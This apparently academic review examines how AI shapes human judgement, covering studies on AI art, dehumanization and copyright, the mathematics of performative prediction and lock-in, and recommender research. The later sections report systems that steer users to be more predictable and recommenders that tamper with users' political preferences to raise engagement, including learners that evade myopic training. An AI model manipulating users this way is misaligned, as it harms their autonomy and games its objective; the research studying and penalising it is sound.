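But the participants rated the attributes straight after reading, so the effect may have been brief. They had also only read about AI. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may react differently, especially if it jokes and seems to have a personality, because humor and personality may no longer strike her as distinctively human. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people will get used to advances in AI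 or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines.

The ratings also don't show whether anyone classifies cases differently. Every participant presumably still counted every person as human. Researchers could test for a change by asking how typical various people are as examples of a human being. If humour and personality have become more important to the category, a brilliant but humourless chess player should seem less typical than before.

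### The penalty for AI art

Researchers can also look for contrast in art by keeping the work the same and changing only what they tell people about its maker. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, did this in four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

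Millet and colleagues interpret this as a defence of a worldview in which creativity belongs to humans. That may be right, but the result could occur without anyone changing what they count as creative. Someone who has always thought that creative work needs a human maker will, without changing her standard, call the picture less creative once she learns that no human made it. To show that she had redrawn the category, researchers would have to test her before and after she encountered AI art and find that human origin mattered more to her afterwards.

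How much people admire a work seems to be connected to who they think made it, even when the work isn't labeled as human or AI-made. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love a piece of AI-generated art think a human made it. They may love it because they think so, or they may infer a human maker from how good it is.

If people are growing used to AI art, the penalty should have shrunk since 2023. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gives some reason to think it may have. In this preregistered experiment, 254 people read one of two pieces of fiction, each about 200 words long, with a label saying a human wrote it, a label saying an AI wrote it, or no author line. The label made no systematic difference to average ratings.

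Comparing the 2026 experiment with the earlier ones is a poor way to measure change over time. It used very short stories rather than paintings, and people may never have penalised AI fiction as much. It was also much smaller. With about 85 readers per label, it had an 80% chance, by the usual calculation, of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller penalty. To find out whether attitudes have changed, somebody would need to show the pictures from 2023, with the same labels and questions, to a similar sample today.

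Even a real fall in the penalty might reflect a change in what people believe about AI writing, rather than in what they count as creative work. Todasco and Cesare found that the label affected how much effort people thought had gone into the story, and that readers who inferred more effort enjoyed it more, even among those who thought an AI had written it. If people have since learned that some writers spend days revising a story with an assistant, they might infer more effort from the label "AI-written" and penalise it less, while caring about effort as much as before.

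Readers with more positive attitudes to AI were more willing to recommend the AI-labelled stories, but not the human-labelled ones. An average could therefore stay at zero even while two groups move in opposite directions.

### When other people seem less human

Contact with machines can also have the opposite effect, which psychologists call assimilation, where a judgement moves towards the comparison case. People who think about a politician caught in a scandal, for example, trust politicians in general less, because the example has become part of their picture of the group. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, proposed that a machine with apparent emotions could enter people's picture of humanity in the same way. Because people still credit such a machine with less of a mind than a person, that picture would become less human.

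In the first study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, and they were more supportive of treating workers harshly, such as by replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group.

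In a later study, Kim and McGill gave 280 people an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. The participants then placed both AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being).

| | AI described as emotionally limited | AI described as emotionally gifted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of AI | 26.6 | 40.9 | +14.3 |
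| Rating of an average person | 83.4 | 77.8 | −5.7 |

The gap between ratings of humans and AI narrowed by about 20 points. Nearly three quarters of this came from higher ratings of AI, which can happen without any change in how people see humans. The 5.7-point fall in ratings of humans is more surprising, but it has more than one possible explanation. The comparison article stressed that AI can't really feel, which may have raised ratings of humans in that group. Participants also rated humans and AI on the same scale, so they may have adjusted one rating to fit the other.

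Another of the studies makes these explanations less likely. In it, 651 people read about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, a program that diagnoses illnesses or a simple survey tool. They then answered questions about people in general, such as whether others are mechanical and cold. Scores for seeing people as less than fully human averaged 3.12 out of 7 after the therapist, 2.92 after the diagnostic program and 2.86 after the survey tool. The last two averages did not differ significantly. So apparent emotion, rather than intelligence alone, seems to have raised the scores.

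Kim and McGill also looked for effects on behaviour. After reading about poor working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, participants in the study with the two articles chose which gift card they would receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally gifted AI, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of the others. The choice had real consequences, but an enthusiastic article about AI might also have made a technology company more appealing. The last study is less open to that objection. Dolan (2025) reports in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* that 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the company's human customer service staff. Those who read that the assistant was emotionally skilled were less likely to donate.

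### When the effect reverses

Assimilation reversed when the machine was plainly unlike a human. Kim and McGill showed each of 451 people either the dancing video or the parkour video. Some then read that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. The table shows how far each group saw people as less than fully human, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary robot | Robot with superhuman vision |
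|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

Dancing made people seem less human when the robot was ordinary, but more human when it was superhuman. Kim and McGill's explanation is that people absorb a machine with familiar abilities into their picture of humans, but use one with alien abilities as a standard to compare humans with. The reversal also counts against the idea that people look down on humans because machines outperform them, since the superhuman robot should then have made people seem even less human.

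A toy calculation shows what this account predicts as machines improve. Let k be the share of a person's picture of humanity that a machine takes up. If she rates people at 83.4 without the machine and the machine at 40.9, the combined rating is

83.4(1 − k) + 40.9k = 83.4 − 42.5k

The observed 77.8 implies a k of about 0.13. If she rated the machine at 70 and k stayed the same, the fall would shrink from 5.6 points to 1.8. A more humanlike machine may take up more of the picture, but it also pulls the average down less. The effect should therefore be strongest for machines that seem human enough to include but still well short of a person.

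It is hard to predict in which direction today's assistants would shift users' views. An assistant that comforts its user after a bad day resembles the virtual therapist, but it may also speak fifty languages and read a long book in seconds. All these experiments measured reactions to a short video or description, and none followed people who talked to an assistant for months.

These results are compatible with the AI Effect because the two lines of research measure different things. Santoro and Monin asked which attributes matter for being human, which is about how much each attribute counts toward the category. Kim and McGill asked how far people have such attributes, which is a question about people rather than the category. Someone could come to think both that warmth is more essential to being human and that most people have less of it. On this reading, assimilation doesn't require a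 category shift, though it could matter just as much to the people affected.

People may also judge themselves differently from how they judge others. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own capacities to act and to feel more highly after seeing a language model's responses than before, but considered these capacities less uniquely human. The drop in perceived uniqueness may reflect only a new belief about machines, since a capacity is no longer uniquely human if a machine has it. Answering the same questions twice may also have affected the ratings.

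### Seeing people as language models

In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (May 2026) proposed that people may begin to hold what he calls LLMorphism, the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. Someone might conclude that people think like the machine because the machine can talk like a person. This doesn't follow, because different processes can produce similar sentences.

Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People might reason that because LLMs and humans produce similar language, they also think in similar ways. Or people might pick up the vocabulary used for LLMs and begin to describe a false memory as a hallucination and their upbringing as training data. Unlike dehumanization, LLMorphism need not involve contempt for anyone, and people can apply it to themselves.

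This is a hypothesis, and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He also expects people who believe in a soul to resist it, along with nurses, therapists and others whose work keeps reminding them of what language leaves out. Earlier technologies, including hydraulics and computers, also supplied metaphors for the mind, and people may use such a metaphor without basing their reasoning on it.

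An experiment would therefore need to test people's judgments, not just count how many say "hallucinate". It could ask participants to judge two students, one who gives fluent answers but can't apply them and one who stumbles over her words but solves the problem. If assistant users became more likely than controls to say that the fluent student understands, their category of understanding would probably have changed. Agreeing that people predict and recombine what they have learned would not be enough to show such a change, because Capraro accepts that they do.

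### How copyright law keeps a category fixed

Courts can keep applying an old criterion for creative work even though public opinion about who can be creative may change. US copyright law protects original works of authorship, and the courts have held that an author must be human. The leading case concerns *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register it. As NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* explains, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, ruling that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects a work only if a person originally created it.

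The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That leaves the ruling in place, although the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). The Copyright Office holds that copyright does not extend to purely AI-generated material (*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, 2025).

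Under this rule, a picture has no copyright unless a human is its author, however original it is and however many people would call its maker creative. Even if every American came to think of image generators as artists, Thaler's picture would remain unprotected until Congress changed the Act or a court interpreted it differently. The rule is therefore not evidence of what the public thinks. It also does not contradict people who call AI creative, since they can consistently believe that only humans should own copyrights.

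The requirement of a human author doesn't settle how much a person must contribute to count as the author of something an AI generated. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the law firm McBrayer, he wrote more than 600 prompts, but the Copyright Office rejected his application three times and he sued. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that the Office argues applicants must limit their claims to their human contributions. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared.

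Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, points out that the legal notion of an author has changed with technology and institutions. Cao proposes that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape how a work develops. Someone can write many prompts and pick the best result while mostly choosing among options the system supplied. On that test, Allen's 600 prompts would not settle whether he was the author. One would have to know why he made each change, and whether he could have taken the picture in a direction that Midjourney's outputs did not already suggest.

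## Modelling an assistant that changes the judgements it is scored by

Trials can show whether an assistant moves its users' judgements, but they rarely follow the loop in which the provider collects the changed judgements as ratings, retrains the assistant on them and releases it to the same people. Mathematical models of this loop can show where it settles, and whether the provider could detect any change from its own scores. These models build on the idea of performativity, in which a description, prediction or model changes the thing it describes.

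### Performativity before machine learning

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, J. L. Austin called sentences such as "I promise" performative utterances because a person who says "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one.

Classifying people can change them too, though more slowly. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect in *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books. Experts classify people, the people change in response, and the classification no longer fits them. Tsou (2025) adds that experts then have to revise the classification, which completes the loop.

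Hacking's main example is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, and more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became one of the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to bring out more. Hacking argues that by 1985 having multiple personalities was a way to experience oneself and to deal with family and employers, which it had not been in 1955. The category "AI friend" could change through a similar loop if companies sell a product under that name, users learn to treat it as one, and their habits change what people expect of an AI friend.

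The sociologist Michel Callon applied performativity to economics. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange, where traders buy and sell rights to trade shares later at a fixed price. A famous pricing formula fitted the exchange's prices well. They argue that this was because markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, and because traders used the theory to profit from prices that departed from it, rather than because the formula described an existing pattern. The fit, which Brisset dates to 1973–1987, was therefore weak evidence that the formula had been right about prices beforehand. Similarly, when an assistant correctly predicts its users' ratings, this is weak evidence that it was right about their judgements beforehand, because it may have changed them.

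### The mathematics of retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea into the theory of machine learning. Here, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z stands for a piece of data, such as one user's rating. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on z, for example the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating.

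Standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when the provider deploys the model θ. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

E stands for the average. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produced. A stable model θₛ therefore satisfies

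θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

A provider can check stability by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would respond to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point give the provider no reason to think another model would be better.

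In repeated retraining, the provider fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here t counts the rounds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, so that W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models θ and θ′. Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between their parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. The smoothness β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the remaining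 distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose everyone answers 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 if it predicts less. No prediction is stable, and the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

### A worked example with friend ratings

In this invented example, users rate an assistant from 0 (a tool) to 100 (a friend). The provider's model predicts their mean rating, so θ is a single number. The higher the prediction, the more warmly the provider makes the assistant behave, and warmth raises the ratings:

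mean rating = 10 + 0.5θ

Before deployment, users who have only seen a neutral demonstration give a mean rating of 10, and the provider correctly predicts 10. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 5, so even a perfect prediction of the mean has an average squared error of 25.

| Stage | Prediction | Users' mean rating | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 10 | 10 | 25 |
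| First release | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Retrained once | 15 | 17.5 | 31.25 |
| Retrained twice | 17.5 | 18.75 | 26.6 |
| After many rounds | 20 | 20 | 25 |

With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Here ε is 0.5, and each round halves the distance to 20.

An engineer who watched only the error would see a problem appear at the first release and then see retraining fix it. By the end, the error is as low as before deployment, but users' ratings have doubled.

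The stable point, θ = 20, is also optimal because it minimises the performative risk, 25 + (10 − 0.5θ)². Neither stability nor optimality shows that the change was good. The risk depends only on how well predictions match the ratings that follow, so it would be 25 at this point whether the users had found a valuable companion or lost touch with their friends.

Ratings can also converge after a large change. If the influence were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the condition would still hold, but the ratings would settle at 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. At 0.9 they would approach 100, the top of the scale.

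The higher ratings aren't necessarily a category shift either, since the assistant did become warmer. To model a shift, z would have to be something like the rating of a fixed description of a person.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means moving people towards data that are easier to fit. After the first release in the example, the mean rating is 15, so a provider that only learns will predict 15. A provider that knew the formula could predict 20 straight away. That prediction has an error of 50 on the existing ratings, but the error falls to 25 once users respond.

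Steering can also improve a model's score when it makes predictions less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models, and their calculation also applies to users. Suppose two equally large groups answer yes or no to "Is your assistant a friend?" If the model predicts 50% for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second say yes. For each percentage point that the prediction for a group moves away from 50%, the share who actually say yes moves a fifth of a point in the same direction.

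Retraining settles at predictions of 75% and 25%, which are correct. But predicting 83% and 17% lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, even though the true shares then move only to about 77% and 23%. The error falls because individual answers are easier to guess when a group is closer to unanimous. A provider that minimises this error, called performative risk, therefore has a reason to make its users more predictable, even if nobody at the company wants to change users' minds.

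### How far a provider can move its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can move the people who use its system:

P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, |U| is the number of users, and the sum runs over every user u. F is the set of actions the company could take, such as updates. The current data about user u is z(u), and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the company took action f. The function dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are.

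An investigator can choose what z stands for, such as the boundary of a user's category of friend. Suppose an update would lower that boundary by 8 points for half of the users and raise it by 4 for the rest. The average change is only −2 points because the opposite movements partly cancel. Performative power depends on the average distance moved, regardless of direction. That average is 6 points, so the provider's performative power is at least 6.

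Testing one action gives a minimum for performative power, since another action might have a larger effect. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this for online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results over about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. Moving it down and adding advertisements or shopping boxes cut them by 66%. This is strong evidence of power over clicks but little evidence of power over categories, which people may change only after months. The same method could work for a chatbot if an extension altered its replies.

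Hardt and colleagues also proved that a company with little performative power gains little from steering. In their simple economic model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two companies with perfectly interchangeable products have none. Two assistants are not perfectly interchangeable if one has a record of a user's conversations from the past year.

Even where competition reduces each provider's influence, it may not protect users' categories. If every popular assistant is warm, a provider that makes its own colder may only lose users to a rival. That provider then has little power to change what users count as a friend, although all the assistants together may already have changed it.

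### Settling down despite a strong influence

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a result that holds however people respond to the model. The original convergence condition left some hope that an assistant with a very strong influence could be detected because retraining it would never settle. The new result largely removes that hope.

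Some algorithms update a model round after round. An algorithm's regret over T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round, Regret/T, shrinks towards zero as T grows. Farina and Perdomo showed that if a provider keeps all T models and picks one at random for each use, this mixture is performatively stable to within Regret/T.

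The proof works because regret and stability both compare the deployed models with a fixed alternative on the data those models produced. Regret uses the data the provider collected, while stability uses the underlying averages, but the difference is random noise that averages out to zero. In the example where predictions alternated between 1 and 0, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round makes the predictions settle near ½.

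Farina and Perdomo present this as an explanation of why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. It is good news for a provider that wants its model to stop changing, but it makes stability even less reassuring to someone judging an assistant, because a stable mixture exists whether the influence is weak or strong.

The theorem may not describe assistants closely. The standard regret guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use are for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, and a language model's loss is not convex in its parameters. Convergence can also be slow. For general convex losses, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. If a company counts each release as a round, a few years of releases will be too few to shrink the bound much.

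### Detecting drift that a model causes

Engineers already monitor deployed models for drift, or change in the incoming data, but the usual alarms don't identify its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for performative drift, which is drift caused by a model's own predictions.

The CheckerBoard method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It divides the cases into bands, for example by income, and labels the bands alternately 1 and 0, regardless of the true labels. After a fixed period it swaps the labels. If one kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular label, and the trend reverses after each swap, the predictions are probably the cause, because outside events are unlikely to coincide with the swaps.

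In simulations, the method usually detected performative drift when the effect was strong or the periods were long, and it gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. A standard detector that monitors for rising errors found none of the drift, because feedback can make predictions more accurate. Another standard detector, which monitors the data themselves, did well with one of the two models tested but could not distinguish performative drift from other kinds.

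Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known performative drift, so they added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. CheckerBoard worked on two and failed on the third, where one class made up only 0.172% of cases. It also requires deliberate mistakes, which may be unethical if people rely on the predictions. Finally, it tests for changes in which cases turn up, whereas a category shift changes how people sort the same cases.

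They also found that a test has to catch the drift before the model reaches a stable state, after which the data stop changing. It may therefore be too late to test an assistant that people have used for years this way, but its provider could still vary the assistant's behaviour at random. In the friend example, suppose the prediction has reached 20 and the provider then treats a random half of users as if it were 10. Their mean rating falls to 15 while the others stay at 20. A 10-point difference in prediction causes a 5-point difference in ratings, so the influence is 0.5, and the rating without any influence would be 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. This recovers the original rating, provided that users respond as they would have at the start.

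### The lock-in hypothesis

Performative prediction takes the population's response as given. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead models how that response arises when users learn from an assistant that learns from them. It suggests that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In the model, one assistant and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps receiving noisy measurements of it. The users also take account of the assistant's estimate, and the assistant takes account of theirs. The weight λ₁ is how much the assistant trusts each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the assistant's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's stated confidence as much as one's own.

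A user double-counts information when she treats the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, because the estimate partly repeats what she and others told it earlier. Each trip from the assistant to the users and back multiplies the weight of old information by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the repeated information fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old information grows exponentially, and new measurements can't outweigh it because they arrive at a steady rate. The group then becomes increasingly confident in an estimate that is wrong because of early noise.

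With 100 users and weights of 0.05, the factor is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and beliefs converge on the truth. With weights of 0.2, the factor is 4, so early information counts 4 times as much after one round trip and 16 times after two. Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 users, any weights above 0.1 meet it.

How weak the requirement for lock-in is depends on how trust changes as the number of users grows. If the assistant averages its users' views instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the factor is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the assistant more than themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. They also leave out forces that could break the loop, such as fact-checking and knowledge that an assistant gains from sources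 other than its users.

They next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and converged near one end of the scale. The average opinion on whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. But the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. They also used the same model for every role, so the convergence may reflect the model's own tendencies more than how people would behave.

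The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

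Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. To check whether the same held for individuals, Qiu and colleagues analysed the most active 1% of users, allowing for time, language and other differences. All six measures pointed to less diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

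A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from recent human data. It may be better at some tasks and so attract a narrower set of requests. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. The measure also tracks only which concepts people mention, so it can't show what they mean by them. Users could discuss fewer subjects without changing any belief.

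Glickman and Sharot's experiment with the sad and happy faces is better evidence that such a loop can start. It covered only one turn of the loop, so it doesn't show that a population would lock in.

### Which assumptions fail for conversation

In the basic theory of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. In the friend example, ratings would return to 10 as soon as the provider withdrew its influence. A user who has confided in an assistant for a year may not return to their old ratings so easily, and the order in which someone meets a warm assistant and a cold one may affect the expectations they end up with. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far, so stability is still possible when earlier models have lasting effects. But these effects make the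 simple test of varying the prediction less reliable, because users may still respond out of habits they formed under the old behaviour.

The convergence condition also assumes that models with similar parameters have similar effects. A provider can change an assistant's personality with one written instruction, without changing any parameters. Even two assistants that users rate equally may affect them differently, for example if one encourages them to call their friends and the other encourages them to keep talking to it.

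Each user in the lock-in model hears only from the assistant, but real users also talk to other people, who could correct the assistant's errors or spread them. These conversations also make performative power harder to measure, because an experiment on a few users may miss effects that appear only when everyone they know uses the assistant too.

A more basic problem is that all these models treat the meaning of the data as fixed. A rating of 20 counts as the same judgement in the first round and the tenth, even if users have redefined "friend" in between. The lock-in model has a true value that the group can miss, but there may be no true value for how much a friend should need you. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that their framework does not adequately capture Hacking's looping effect, in which the categories themselves change. A provider could add a user's category boundary to the data and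 model how it moves, but only after someone had noticed that it might move and begun to measure it.

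## What recommender systems show about induced preference change

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos and products that people see online. Companies train them on users' behaviour, which earlier recommendations may already have influenced. Researchers have used simulations to study when changing what people want would improve such a system's measured performance, and field experiments to test whether real feeds change people's opinions. This work examines preferences and opinions rather than categories, but it covers products people have used for years.

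### How changing people can raise an engagement score

Companies usually judge a recommender by engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. A recommender can score well by showing people what they already want, or by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a platform may have more content for some preferences than for others, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

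Suppose a user will see 30 political posts. She clicks on 40% of posts from her own side and 10% of those from the other side. Each post from the other side annoys her, which raises her click rate for her own side by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 75%. If the system shows her only posts from her own side, she will click on average 30 × 0.4 = 12 times. If it shows her seven posts from the other side first and then 23 from her own, she will click on average 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 times.

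Each opposing post shown to a user loses 0.3 of a click at first but adds 0.05 of a click to every later post from her own side, so six of those later posts make up the loss. A system that plans for the whole session would show her the opposing posts, but one that counts only the next click never would.

Limiting a system to immediate rewards may not be enough to prevent this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms that are supposed to ignore the future do so. In one test, an algorithm repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by one point, so an algorithm that ignored the future should have defected. The researchers counted cooperation as a failure because it stood for influencing later data to benefit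 from them.

The algorithms passed the test under ordinary training but often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate collected the benefits later, so they were more likely to be copied. Another standard method, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to value only the present reward. It tended to repeat its last action, so it often received the reward for earlier cooperation while cooperating again.

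Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift further. Because the researchers had built the drift into the simulation, the result shows only that a change in the training method can increase it. They also moved each learner to a different set of users at every step, so that influencing its current users would not improve its later performance. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

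The same thing could happen with an assistant. A company might train each version only on users' immediate ratings, then keep whichever version retains the most users after three months. That choice could favour versions that change what users want, even though the training objective doesn't include any future outcomes.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses "user tampering" for cases where a recommender changes a user's opinions to get more engagement later. The paper's test compares the real recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two would act differently in any situation, the real recommender exploits user tampering.

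They give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender's records for the two are identical, but an article about federal politics will probably interest only Alice. A recommender can therefore influence opinions it does not represent, by learning which sequences of articles lead to more clicks.

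In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users were assumed to become more partisan when they saw posts from the opposing side, based on experiments with real social media users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender identified each user's political leaning. In the next quarter, it showed left-wing and right-wing users mainly posts from the other side. In the second half, it showed them posts from their own side, which they now clicked more often. It did not do this to centrists, whose opinions it could not usefully change.

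A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. So a company might lose very little engagement by avoiding tampering. But training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences, and to train it to change those preferences less.

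1. Collect records of what existing recommenders showed each user and what she chose.
2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. If the lists of numbers u and x describe her preferences and an item's features, the item is worth u·x to her. Her chance of choosing it is proportional to how common such items are in the list she sees, multiplied by e^(βu·x). The higher β is, the more reliably she picks what she likes best.
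3. Train a neural network to estimate her current preferences from her history. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the rule, predict her next choice well.
4. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the network and the rule predict a choice, and that choice joins her history before the next round.
5. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust. Carroll and colleagues use two: no change at all, and the change that would occur if she received random recommendations, which they call the natural shift.
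6. Train the recommender to choose items that she would also have valued under the safe shifts.

The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[u(t)·x(t) − u_safe(t)·x(t)]

where x(t) is the item she chooses at time t, u(t) is her preferences at that time, and u_safe(t) is what they would have been under the safe shift. D is large when she values the items only because the recommender changed her. The penalised recommender maximises

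E[u(t)·x(t) + ν₁u(0)·x(t) + ν₂u_random(t)·x(t)]

so it gets credit for what she values now, what she would have valued at the start, and what she would have valued after random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

These experiments used only simulated users, who began with similar preferences. The researchers made users with certain other preferences choose more predictably, so that a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose, judged first by their preferences at the time and then by the two safe shifts.

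| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty was the best of the four by users' current preferences and the worst by their initial ones. Users would have rated it highest in a satisfaction survey at the end. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender did best by both safe shifts, but its engagement was 30% lower. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would consider a 30% drop in engagement slight.

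A real company couldn't look up its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders using only the network's estimates. The penalty worked nearly as well. But when they used the network to evaluate the far-sighted recommender trained without a penalty, its scores on the two safe shifts were 1.28 and 2.05 instead of the true −0.08 and −1.09. The penalised recommender still ranked higher, but the unpenalised one looked much less harmful than it was.

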